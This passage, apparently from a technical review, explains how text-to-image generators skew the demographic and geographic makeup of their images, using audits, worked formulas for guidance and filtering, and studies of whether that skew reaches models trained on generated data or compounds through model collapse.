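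In a separate study of upstream data, *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) traced the places named in image captions. They took three large datasets, including Re-LAION (a cleaned release of LAION), and sampled up to a million English captions from each one for each of 20 common subjects, such as houses, roads and beaches. A language model picked out place names and matched them to countries using a geographical database, and a classifier removed images that did not show the subject.

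The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that named a place, while African countries accounted for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. Countries with larger economies tended to appear more often, with a rank correlation of about 0.82. South America's share was higher among Spanish captions, at 26.4%.

These figures leave out captions that named no place, which were more than half of the total. In Re-LAION, they made up 55.1% of captions overall and 83% of those for kitchens. If Americans seldom mention that a kitchen is in America, the true American share could be even higher.

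Basu and colleagues also compared the captions with real-world counts for eight subjects. For 47.5% of countries, their share of Re-LAION's house captions was less than two thirds of their share of actual houses.

A shortage of photographs does not fully explain the narrow output. Basu and colleagues generated 250 images per subject and country with Stable Diffusion 1.3, which was trained on LAION's English captions. The real captioned images were on average 2.7 times as varied as the generated ones. The generated images had moderate to high precision but recall close to zero, so they looked fairly realistic but represented very little of the real range. Generated Indian cars looked old and battered even though the dataset contained many kinds, which suggests that generation itself can narrow the range further.

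### Faces from recent generators

Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, audited eight open generators released between 2023 and 2025, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. They prompted each generator for a photorealistic portrait of a person, naming either one of six emotions or none. They kept 1,000 faces for each generator and prompt, 56,000 in all, and used the FairFace classifier to estimate gender, race and age.

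The table gives results for the prompt without an emotion. The "expected" column is the product of the three columns before it, which would be the share of young Black women if age, gender and race were independent. "Young" means under 40.

| Source | Young | Female | Black | Young Black women, expected | Young Black women, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 62.7% | 49.7% | 16.9% | 5.3% | – |
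| FLUX-Schnell | 78.5% | 36.0% | 8.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Proteus | 91.6% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 97.4% | 17.2% | 13.9% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| SANA 1.5 | 100% | 95.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hunyuan-DiT | 94.9% | 82.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen-Image | 82.1% | 12.7% | 20.1% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Kolors | 93.0% | 46.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Wan2.1 | 98.1% | 47.2% | 20.0% | 9.3% | 6.4% |

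Four generators produced no young Black women, mainly because they produced hardly any Black faces. Stable Diffusion 3.5's share of Black faces was not far below the world figure, but few of those faces were of young women. Separate counts by race, age and gender would not show this gap. Wei and colleagues see the same pattern in FLUX and Qwen-Image, but with only 1,000 images from each generator, the shortfalls from the expected share could be due to chance.

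Older people were under-represented more consistently. Wei and colleagues sorted 1,000 faces from each generator into 24 combinations of age, gender and race. On average, a generator produced fewer than ten faces for 16.5 of the combinations. Seven of the eight rarest combinations were of people aged 60 or over.

Naming an emotion in the prompt also changed the age, race and gender of the people generated. Averaged over the eight generators, asking for an angry person cut the share of faces aged 20 to 39 from 80.3% to 40.4% and raised the share aged 40 to 59 from 7.5% to 53.8%. Asking for a disgusted person raised the share of white faces from 49.0% to 81.4% and cut the share of Asian faces from 26.3% to 2.1%. Anger, disgust, fear and sadness all produced more men, while happiness changed the demographic mix least. An emotion-recognition dataset made with such prompts would link anger with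 middle age, and a model trained on it might learn to detect age instead of expression.

The Western and Chinese generators had similar skews on average, but individual generators differed widely. About 90% of the faces Hunyuan produced were Asian, but the other Chinese generators produced a far smaller share of Asian faces than would match China's population. Prompting in Chinese did not generally help. With Kolors, it reduced the share of women from 46.2% to 0.3%, although the Chinese prompt did not specify a gender.

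### Whether newer generators do better

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, compared three versions of Stable Diffusion using ten occupations, ten personal descriptions and 50 images per prompt. They measured skew by the mean absolute deviation from equal shares:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|x_i - \frac{1}{N}\right|$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the share of group *i* and *N* is the number of groups. With two genders, the score is how far the more common gender's share is above 50%, so the table gives that gender's average share instead. With the six racial groups in the study, the score runs from 0 for equal shares to 0.278 when everyone belongs to one group.

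| Measure | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the more common gender, occupations | 91.7% | 95.6% | 99.0% |
| Share of the more common gender, descriptions | 89.1% | 85.7% | 91.1% |
| Racial deviation, occupations | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.166 |
| Racial deviation, descriptions | 0.170 | 0.157 | 0.154 |

Gender skew in occupations worsened with each version. The share of men in images of cooks, for example, rose from 55% to 100%. The racial scores changed little, but the groups being stereotyped changed. The share of Asian faces for "poor person" rose from 25.5% in version 1.5 to 70.5% in SDXL, and for "illegal person" it rose from zero to 67.3%. SDXL was better at following prompts that explicitly contradicted a stereotype, such as one asking for a wealthy African man, but it still followed them only partly.

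Newer generators also tend to show less geographical variety. *DIG In* found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generally had higher precision and coverage than version 2.1, perhaps because of extra training on attractive images. In *GeoDiv*, the average diversity score fell from 0.43 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 0.37 for version 3, 0.35 for version 3.5 and 0.32 for FLUX.1-dev.

FLUX images looked richer everywhere, with an average affluence of 3.82 compared with 2.41 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the gap between rich and poor countries was less apparent. But nearly everything looked new, and the diversity score for maintenance was only 0.15. FLUX put objects in more realistic settings. For example, 84% of its chairs were indoors, compared with 88% in GeoDE and only 1.4% for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

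Closed commercial generators also produce biased images. Park, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six generators in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* and found that, on average, 25.9% of the photos from the proprietary ones were biased. The figure was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. Bias in the photos mostly appeared as subtle visual cues, which a count of faces by gender or race could easily miss.

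Newer generators follow explicit instructions better, and some get certain proportions right. Wan2.1, for example, generates nearly equal numbers of men and women. But when the prompt doesn't specify which group or place to show, newer generators are not reliably more representative than older ones, and Stable Diffusion's images have become less balanced by gender.

### Errors in the labels

Generated people have no actual gender, race or age, so auditors can only label how they look. Wei and colleagues report that the FairFace classifier is 97% accurate for gender, 90% for race and 73% for age on real photographs. Most of its age mistakes are between neighbouring age groups, so they don't explain why almost no generated people look over 60.

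Classification errors affect small groups most. If a group's true share is *p*, the classifier recognises a fraction *t* of its members, and it wrongly assigns a fraction *f* of everyone else to the group, the measured share is

$$q = p\,t + (1 - p)\,f$$

Suppose *t* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.02. An audit will then estimate 46% for a group that makes up half of the images, and 2.9% for a group that makes up 1%, nearly three times its true share. An audit can therefore overstate how well a nearly missing group is represented.

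Race is much harder to label than gender. Wu and colleagues ran two classifiers for each. The gender classifiers agreed on 91.88% of images, but the race classifiers agreed on only 55.75%. Two people labelled the disputed images, and the researchers discarded the 6.7% that still had no majority label. This is more careful than relying on one classifier, but it may remove images of people with a mixed or ambiguous appearance.

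Wei and colleagues combined Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into a single group because FairFace often confused them. Human raters also confused them, although they identified white, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time. The audit therefore cannot show whether a generator leaves out Indian people but includes Latino people. Most of these studies also use only two genders, so they don't measure how generators represent non-binary people.

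Wei and colleagues also tested FairFace on generated faces, using the gender, race and age in the prompt as the correct labels. FairFace did well, but a prompt that names a race may produce faces unusually typical of that race, which would be easier to classify than those in the main audit.

Geographical audits have a similar weakness. Hall and colleagues measured similarity with Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, which has few photographs from outside the West. Inception may therefore be worse at telling apart the kinds of stove found in West Asia than those found in Europe.

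### The choice of benchmark

Whether a group is under-represented also depends on what its share is compared with. Suppose that 56% of the software developers in a generator's images look white. That would match the US workforce, but it would be more than three times an equal share among six racial groups and about five times the white share of the world's population, which Wei and colleagues put at around 11%.

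Equal shares are an easy target to calculate, but measuring images against them counts every real difference as bias. If 90% of the people in an occupation are women, a set of images with the same proportion would have a gender deviation of 0.4 out of a possible 0.5. Targets based on labour or census figures avoid this problem, but they include existing inequalities, and most audits of occupations use figures from the United States alone.

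Wei and colleagues compared the generated images with both world and regional population figures. White people were less over-represented in the Western generators' images when the benchmark was the United States and Europe rather than the world. Young adults were over-represented against both benchmarks, so this is probably the study's most reliable finding.

The choice of photographs can reverse a result. Hall and colleagues found that adding the region to the prompt lowered the scores for Africa when they used GeoDE but raised them when they used Dollar Street. Dollar Street has more photographs of poor homes, so stereotyped images of African poverty resemble it more closely. A higher score may therefore mean only that the benchmark and the generator have the same emphasis.

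For someone building a training set, it is often most useful to compare generated images with the people and places where the downstream model will be used. Finding out whether the generator has made a skew worse requires comparing its images with its own training data, which outsiders cannot do for most commercial generators. Bianchi and colleagues describe their results as amplification, but they compared the images with the US workforce, not with the photographs on which Stable Diffusion was trained. If 95% of the software developers in those photographs looked white, most of the skew in the output would have come from the training data.

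## How a generator's skew enters a dataset

A skew can enter a generated dataset at several points between the upstream photographs and the finished images. To separate these points, it helps to write the images that a prompt *c* produces as a mixture over groups *g*:

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_g p(g \mid c)\, p(x \mid g, c)$$

The weight *p*(*g* | *c*) is the share of images that show group *g*, and *p*(*x* | *g*, *c*) describes what the images of that group look like. If 30% of the images from "a photo of an engineer" show women, the weight for women is 0.3.

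A group with too few images has a low weight. If a group's images have too little variety, *p*(*x* | *g*, *c*) covers only a few kinds of picture, and if the images are inaccurate, the distribution covers kinds that hardly exist in reality. A stereotyped association is a difference in *p*(*x* | *g*, *c*) between groups that is unrelated to the label.

Suppose that 30% of the engineers in a set of generated images are women, and that 90% of the women but only 20% of the men sit at desks. Desks then appear in 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% of the images, and 66% of the engineers at desks are women. If someone generates more women until the genders are equal, that figure rises to 82%, so a desk becomes an even better clue that the engineer is a woman.

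### Upstream counts and captions

A generator learns its weights mainly from the upstream data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used trained classifiers to label the apparent gender and race of nearly 200 million people in that dataset. They counted how often each gender appeared in images whose captions mentioned particular categories. A linear fit on these counts predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on the data. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the counts explain much of the skew and that a sizeable part has other causes.

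The way people write captions is probably one of those causes. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found that 59.5% of the captions for LAION images of 62 occupations stated a gender. People seem to mention gender more often when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of the captions for images of female mechanics stated the gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics.

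This lowers the share of women among the photographs whose captions have no gender word. Suppose 20 of every 100 photographs of mechanics show women. At the rates above, about 6 of the women and 56 of the men have captions without a gender word. A generator that reproduced its training data perfectly would then show women in about 10% of its images for the prompt "mechanic", half their share of all the photographs.

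### What the generator adds when a prompt names no group

A prompt such as "a person playing music" does not specify the person's gender, the instrument or the room. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, studied how three versions of Stable Diffusion fill in such details. They took captions about a "person", replaced that word with "woman" or "man", and generated images from all three wordings with the same seed. They did the same with sentences about professions.

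The images from neutral prompts were consistently more similar to the "man" images than to the "woman" images. With one set of captions and Stable Diffusion 1.4, the neutral text vectors had an average similarity of 0.931 to the masculine ones and 0.909 to the feminine ones, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. For the finished latents, the figures were 0.798 and 0.770. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia conclude that the bias starts in the text encoder. Their conclusion fits version 1.4 better than the later versions, where the gap between the masculine and feminine similarities was only 0.002 for the text vectors but about as large as before for the latents. The denoising network may therefore add much of the skew.

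Changing the gender word in a prompt also changed the image's layout and the objects around the person. In one test with Stable Diffusion 2.0, among images made from gendered prompts, "man" prompts produced 91% of the baseball teams, while "woman" prompts produced 89% of the families and 78% of the salads. The differences were mainly in objects that the prompt did not mention, and most of the tests found no significant difference between genders for objects that it did.

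### Guidance

Guidance exaggerates the difference between the estimates with the prompt and with an empty prompt. Ideally, a guidance scale of *s* would produce images from the distribution

$$p_s(x \mid c) \propto p(x \mid c)^s \, p(x)^{1-s}$$

where *p*(*x*) describes the images from the empty prompt. Assume that no image belongs to two groups, and that the prompt changes how common each group is but not what its members look like. For an image of group *g*, *p*(*x* | *c*) is then *p*(*g* | *c*) *p*(*x* | *g*), and *p*(*x*) is *p*(*g*) *p*(*x* | *g*). Substituting these into the formula gives the new weights:

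$$p_s(g \mid c) \propto p(g \mid c)^s \, p(g)^{1-s}$$

If a prompt gives 70% men and 30% women without guidance, and the empty prompt gives equal numbers, the ratio of men to women at guidance scale *s* is (0.7/0.3)<sup>*s*</sup>. Men make up about 84% of the images at a scale of 2 and over 99% at 7.5.

The larger group doesn't always gain. Under these assumptions, a group grows only if it is more common with the prompt than with the empty prompt. If the prompt gives 60% women but the empty prompt gives 70%, guidance reduces the share of women:

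| Guidance scale | Share of men (prompt 70%, empty prompt 50%) | Share of women (prompt 60%, empty prompt 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extra guidance) | 70% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 49% |
| 4 | 97% | 28% |
| 7.5 | 99.8% | 8% |

Real guided sampling only approximates this distribution. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues prove in *What does guidance do?* (2024) that its samples follow a different one. The difference arises because the generator works with noisy images, and combining two noisy distributions by the formula gives a different result from combining the clean ones and then adding noise. In one of their examples, two classes do not overlap, so the ideal distribution is the same at every guidance scale, yet strong guidance pushed the samples to the edge of the chosen class farthest from the other. Guidance can therefore also reduce variety within a group, which the calculation above rules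 out by assumption.

The shift in weights may also be less extreme in practice. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested a recent FLUX model with prompts whose unguided images split almost evenly between two forms, such as a subject facing left or right. One form became more common as they raised the guidance scale, but some variety remained even at high scales.

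*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of guidance on gender by generating faces for 33 occupations at five guidance scales. With FLUX.2, the gap between an occupation's highest and lowest share of women across the scales averaged 15.9 percentage points. Stronger guidance tended to raise the share of women in occupations where it was above about 63% at the lowest scale, and to reduce it in the others, including some where women were the majority.

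Kim and colleagues attribute this to an empty prompt that favours women, as in the right-hand column of the table. To check, they shifted the empty prompt's text vector towards men, and the threshold moved from 63% to 50%, or from 61% to 52% with Stable Diffusion 3. This is good evidence for their explanation, because changing the supposed cause changed the result as predicted. With four racial groups the pattern was less regular, and the largest group's share fell for some occupations.

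Turning guidance down has limited benefit, because much of the skew may already be present at the low scales that work best for training images. In a small experiment with coloured digits, Kim and colleagues found that about two thirds of the shift happened between the two lowest scales they tested.

Other sampling settings also affect the skew. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portraits of a lawyer and varied the number of denoising steps. The share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased, and it was still rising after image quality had levelled off. In their experiments with smaller datasets, the same trained model could reduce or amplify the skew in its training data, depending on the settings.

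Diffusion models can amplify a skew in their training data even without a prompt or guidance. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) reports that unprompted models trained on celebrity faces, 58.32% of them women, generated a larger majority of women when the networks were deeper.

### Prompt writers and filters

Small changes in a prompt's wording can reverse a skew. In tests by Seshadri and colleagues, "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. A dataset made from a single template therefore inherits that template's skew.

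A language model that expands prompts can determine which demographic groups appear in the images before the generator starts. If it writes "she" in 95 of 100 prompts about nurses, about 95% of the pictures will show women, whatever the generator would have produced from the original prompts. When the text encoder is also a language model, developers give it a system prompt, a standing instruction on how to interpret requests. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found that default system prompts added demographic associations to neutral requests, and that removing the system prompts reduced these associations.

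Prompt expansion can also make the images more diverse. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, had language models rewrite prompts for SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. The rewritten prompts produced more varied and less biased images, though problems remained with disability, and some images strayed from detailed prompts. The outcome depends on the instructions given to the language model, so anyone who uses prompt expansion should count how often each group appears in the prompts as well as in the images.

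Filters change the weights again. If a filter keeps a fraction *a*<sub>g</sub> of the images of group *g*, the new weights are proportional to *a*<sub>g</sub> *p*(*g* | *c*). For example, if 30% of the engineer images show women, and a filter keeps 40% of the images of men and 25% of the images of women, the share of women falls to 21%.

Many pipelines filter images with CLIP, which may well favor some groups over others. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, found that CLIP's features for images of engineering were closer to its features for images of men than to those for images of women. They did not test a filter, so this shows a risk but not how large the effect would be. A filter that keeps only the most typical images will also reduce variety within each group, even if it treats the groups equally.

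### The dispute over amplification

Researchers disagree about how much generators amplify gender bias, partly because they compare the output with different baselines. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) and *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) both compare it with the US workforce. In the second paper, women make up 1% to 18% of the generated scientists but 48% of real ones. These gaps, like the figures from Bianchi and colleagues, may come largely from the upstream data.

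Seshadri and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its own training data. For each of the 62 occupations, they generated 500 images with each of four short prompts and sampled 500 LAION images whose captions named the occupation. They defined amplification as

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where *G* and *T* are the percentages of women in the generated and training images. In their example of engineers, women appear in 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones, so the amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. But women also appear in only 10% of the training images whose captions have no gender words. Compared with those images, the generator amplifies nothing.

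The average amplification fell sharply as the captions and prompts became more alike:

| What they compared | Average amplification, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Short prompts with all captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Short prompts with captions that have no gender words | 8.66 |
| Short prompts with the most similar captions | 6.76 |
| Short prompts with the most similar captions that have no gender words | 4.35 |
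| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates amplification for neutral prompts, because many of the captions name a gender and the generator produced that gender 98.41% of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. The 4.35-point average also combines prompts with very different results, from 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". Seshadri and colleagues excluded from these averages any occupation where the majority switched from one gender to the other.

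These results are convincing evidence that most of the apparent amplification in this generator came from a mismatch between prompts and captions. Some of the rest may come from guidance, which can shift the gender balance more when a short prompt doesn't specify gender. It could also come from CLIP's text encoder, whose training data are not public.

Friedrich and colleagues compared images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 1.83 million LAION images, covering about 150 occupations. The generated images were more skewed than the LAION images for 56% of the occupations, about equally skewed for 22%, and less skewed for the other 22%. Designers, for example, were closer to an even split in the generated images than in LAION. Teachers were almost evenly split in LAION but not in the generated images, and the skew for aides was smaller in the generated images but in the opposite direction.

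These figures are counts of occupations, whereas Seshadri and colleagues measured the size of the change, so both sets of results can be right. Friedrich and colleagues also chose the LAION images with CLIP, whose own gender associations may have affected the selection. Still, the results show that a generator does not always exaggerate the majority, which agrees with the finding that guidance can raise or lower a group's share.

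The 12.57-point figure may be more relevant than the smaller ones to someone building a dataset. A dataset made with short prompts will on average be much more skewed than the upstream photographs of the same occupations, even if the generator learned its captions faithfully. This also strengthens the case for the retrieval baseline, since a search for the occupation's name would return those photographs with their original balance.

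### What naming a group can correct

Naming a group in the prompt mainly changes how often that group appears in the dataset. If half of the prompts ask for a female engineer and half for a male one, the dataset will have roughly equal numbers of each, provided that the generator follows the prompts. Naik and Nushi found that generators sometimes don't, so the images are still worth checking.

Friedrich and colleagues' Fair Diffusion method does something similar without changing the prompt. For each image, a program chooses a gender at random and adds guidance towards it and away from the other. This brought the median share of women to within 4 percentage points of 50%, both for occupations that had favoured men and for those that had favoured women. The method worked less well for "dishwasher", which is also an appliance, and gave unreliable results when the instructions asked for non-binary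 people.

But naming a group doesn't remove stereotyped associations, such as the one between women engineers and desks, and may even add some, because the gender word also affects the surroundings. Prompt writers can break such a link by specifying the setting too, assigning desks and building sites equally often to both genders. This should work fairly well, since objects named in the prompt varied little with gender in tests by Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, but it corrects only the associations the prompt writer thinks of.

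Naming a group in a prompt does not make the images of that group more varied or accurate. If the generator has learned only a narrow or mistaken representation of Nigerian kitchens, even a detailed prompt cannot supply the missing information. It has to come from another source, such as real photographs of those kitchens.

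## Whether the skew reaches models trained on generated images

A skewed dataset does not always produce a skewed model. Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell engineers from nurses using equal numbers of generated images of each, and women make up 10% of the engineers and 90% of the nurses. A woman in this dataset is nine times as likely to be a nurse as an engineer, so gender helps predict the job. A classifier that relies on gender will mislabel real female engineers. But if helmets and hospital uniforms already separate the two jobs, the classifier is less likely to rely on gender. Measuring bias inheritance, the passing of a generator's skew through the dataset into the downstream model, therefore requires testing the trained model.

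Some researchers have tested whether the skew reaches models trained on generated images in medical imaging and face recognition. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (Chen, Hirota and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test for general-purpose models. The results were mixed, although the researchers had expected generated images to amplify bias.

### Replacing real images step by step

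Chen and colleagues wanted to know how models' performance and bias will change as generated images spread across the web and end up in new training sets. Hataya, Bao and Arai (2022), in *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?*, had already tested performance by generating three million Stable Diffusion images to replace real ones. They found that models performed worse when much of their training data was synthetic.

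They started with CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, of which they could still download 2.77 million. After generating an image from each caption with Stable Diffusion 1.5, they replaced a random 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the real images with the generated ones. They trained OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on each mixture and averaged the results of three runs. The captions stayed the same, so any consistent change in the results came from the images.

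They measured bias in OpenCLIP in three ways, always on real photographs. The first is retrieval, scored by how often the image that belongs to a caption is among the model's first five results. If the score is lower for images of women than for images of men, that difference is a subgroup gap. The second is self-similarity, the average similarity between the features of two images from the same group. A high value means that the model represents the group's images as very similar, which may happen when its training data included few of them. The third is person preference, the share of a group's images that the model places closer to a neutral description, such as "a photo of a person", than to one that names the group, such as "a photo of a white person". A group with a high score is closer to how the model represents a person in general.

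The table shows how the gaps between groups changed as the share of generated images rose.

| Measure and test images | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, CC3M | Narrowed | Widened | Unchanged | No clear trend |
| Retrieval, COCO | No clear trend | – | No clear trend | – |
| Self-similarity, FairFace | Narrowed | Narrowed | – | No clear trend |
| Person preference, FairFace | No clear trend | No clear trend | – | No clear trend |

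About half of the twelve comparisons showed no clear trend, and only one gap widened steadily. OpenCLIP's overall retrieval scores hardly changed, even when every training image was generated, so a general loss of accuracy is unlikely to have hidden a growing bias. But the scores were much lower than the original CLIP's at every mixture, because CLIP had trained on about 400 million images.

Chen and colleagues also trained two models that write captions, ClipCap and a plain Transformer model, on COCO, a smaller collection of photographs with captions written by people. They again replaced the photographs in steps of 20%. Here they measured leakage, which is how easily someone could guess a person's gender or skin tone from a caption that does not state it. If captions of women keep mentioning kitchens, the word "kitchen" gives the gender away. To measure this, they hid all the words that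 name a group and trained a classifier to guess the group from the rest. For *N* captions, the leakage is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i \, \mathbf{1}[\text{guess } i \text{ is right}]$$

where *h*<sub>i</sub> is the classifier's confidence in its guess. If it guesses correctly for 60 captions out of 100, with an average confidence of 0.8, the leakage is 0.48, or 48 as a percentage. The final score subtracts the leakage of the human captions in the dataset. A score of 3 therefore means that the model's captions reveal somewhat more than the captions it learned from.

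| Generated share of training images | Skin tone, ClipCap | Skin tone, Transformer | Gender, ClipCap | Gender, Transformer | Caption quality (CIDEr), ClipCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 105.0 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 105.1 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 104.5 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 104.1 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 102.4 |
| 100% | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 84.6 |

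The rise in ClipCap's skin-tone score from 1.1 to 3.1 is the clearest sign of amplification in the captioning results. Chen and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion exaggerated links between skin tone and setting that COCO already contained. However, the score of the other captioner trained on the same images fell from 2.2 to 0.6 and then returned to 2.2. More than half of ClipCap's rise came in the last step, when the quality of its captions fell sharply, which may explain part of the rise.

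Gender leakage depended heavily on the mix of real and generated images. With the Transformer, it more than doubled when a fifth of the images were generated, but it was lower with only generated images than with only real ones. Comparing just two mixtures could therefore have shown either an increase or a decrease. The share of captions that gave the wrong gender showed no steady trend in either model.

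### Two possible explanations

Chen and colleagues suggest that bias often stayed the same because the real images were already as skewed as the generated ones. COCO's validation set has 7,466 images of men and 3,314 of women, and CC3M's has 3,166 images of people with lighter skin and 318 of people with darker skin. This explanation fits the unchanged skin-tone gap in retrieval, but it doesn't explain why the gap between age groups widened, unless the generated images had a different mix of ages. Chen and colleagues present the match between real and generated images only as plausible. Counting the groups in the generated images would test it.

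Chen and colleagues also point out that Stable Diffusion 1.5 often blurs faces when it draws several people. Blurred faces make it harder for a model to learn associations with gender or age, which could explain why some gender gaps narrowed. But blurring hides age at least as well as gender, and the age gap in retrieval widened, so blurring explains some of the results at best. If this explanation is right, the improvement is a by-product of bad images and could disappear with newer generators that draw faces clearly. Chen and colleagues warn against treating such faults as useful features.

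### What the choice of prompts left out

The prompts in the experiment were captions of real images, which left little room for the generator's own defaults to affect the output. These captions often state whether the person is a man or a woman, and generators usually follow them. In tests by Seshadri and colleagues, prompting with training captions removed nearly all of the amplification that short prompts had produced.

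Suppose women appear in 40% of the photographs whose captions name no gender, but in only 20% of the images a generator makes from those captions. If 60% of all captions name a gender and the generator follows them, replacing every photograph with a generated image lowers the share of women by 8 percentage points. If no caption names a gender, the share falls by 20 points. Training sets built from class names or short templates are closer to the second case.

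*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* suggests what such a training set would contain. Girrbach and colleagues wrote 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about everyday activities, objects and settings, and made 200 images per prompt with each of five generators. Women appeared mostly in scenes of care and contact with other people, and men in technical or physical work. Training a captioner on these images would be a harder test than using COCO captions, and a newer generator would also remove the blurred faces.

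There is also evidence that Stable Diffusion has learned associations strong enough to affect a classifier's decisions. In *Exploring Social Bias in Downstream Applications of Text-to-Image Foundation Models*, Saravanan, Kocielnik and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as a classifier. Their program added noise to a portrait, had the network estimate the noise under two prompts, such as "a portrait of a mechanic" and "a portrait of a nurse", and chose the prompt that gave the better estimate. Although the portraits showed no sign of a job, the classifier chose the male-dominated job for 64% of the generated portraits of men and 28% of those of women. Testing with more samples of noise made the classifier more accurate but also widened the difference between men and women.

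Saravanan and colleagues found a related problem when they edited pictures, which is another way to make training data. They took portraits, both real and generated, and had Stable Diffusion turn the people into doctors and chief executives. At the default strength, the edit changed the apparent gender in about 38% of the pictures of women and 7% of those of men. At full strength, the figures were 78% and 6%. Editing a balanced set of photographs this way could make it unbalanced. But they did not train a new model on generated images, so their results show only what a downstream model might inherit.

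### When models learn from earlier models

Most experiments on bias inheritance cover one round, in which a generator makes images and a downstream model learns from them. If people publish the generated images and developers collect them to train the next generator, small errors can build up. Such reuse already happens to some extent, since LAION-5B contains images from earlier generators.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a simple version in which a model labels images but does not generate them. Their example is a set of women in hospitals whose pictures don't show whether they are doctors or nurses. If two thirds are nurses, a classifier that always picks the likelier label will call all of them nurses. Adding its labels to the dataset raises the share labeled as nurses above two thirds, and the next model learns from that. A classifier that instead labels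 a random two thirds as nurses keeps the overall proportions right, but it mislabels about 44% of the pictures instead of 33%.

They proved that the second kind of behaviour limits the damage. If each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the current model, and training increases the bias by at most δ each time, then after any number of rounds

$$\text{bias amplification} \;\le\; \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

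The bound is 2δ when people supply half of the new labels and 5δ when they supply a fifth, so it is helpful only if δ is small. In a test on small images, half of them of dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels.

The results were much worse on imSitu, a collection of photographs of activities. In the activities that Taori and Hashimoto selected for their skew towards women, 70% of the human labels were female, but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when models made 80% of the labels and 95% when they made half. In activities with a male skew, predictions shifted towards men. Most of the increase came from training the first model, before any feedback. A downstream model can therefore amplify a skew in its training data whether the images are real or generated, and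 this would add to any skew from the generator.

An image generator without guidance resembles the classifier that keeps the proportions, because it samples from what it has learned. Guidance moves it partway towards always producing the most likely output. The guidance scale therefore matters in experiments where generators train on one another's images.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) ran such experiments on faces with StyleGAN2, an older kind of generator, and on handwritten digits with a small diffusion model. When each generator was trained only on its predecessor's output, without guidance or a similar setting, the images became less realistic and less varied, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible. With guidance, the digits stayed legible but lost variety even faster, until the generator produced essentially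 one version of each digit. Researchers call this kind of decline over generations model collapse. For under-represented groups, the loss of variety is more worrying than the loss of realism, because individual images can still look fine.

### Why rare groups disappear first

Chance alone can remove a rare group. Suppose a dataset has 100 images, one of which shows a wheelchair user, and a generator reproduces the proportions in its training data perfectly. If it makes 100 new images, the chance that none shows a wheelchair user is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. A generator trained on those images would have no examples of wheelchair users, so the group could not return. The chance that the group has disappeared rises to about 73% after five rounds. For a group that starts with ten images, it is under 5%.

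The group may also grow by chance, so its expected share doesn't change. But if the process continues long enough, one group takes over completely. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, report that for language models, each possible outcome's probability of taking over equals its original share. A group that starts at 1% therefore has a 99% chance of being lost. Alemohammad and colleagues proved a similar result about variety. If one repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples from the previous curve, its width eventually shrinks to zero, even without guidance.

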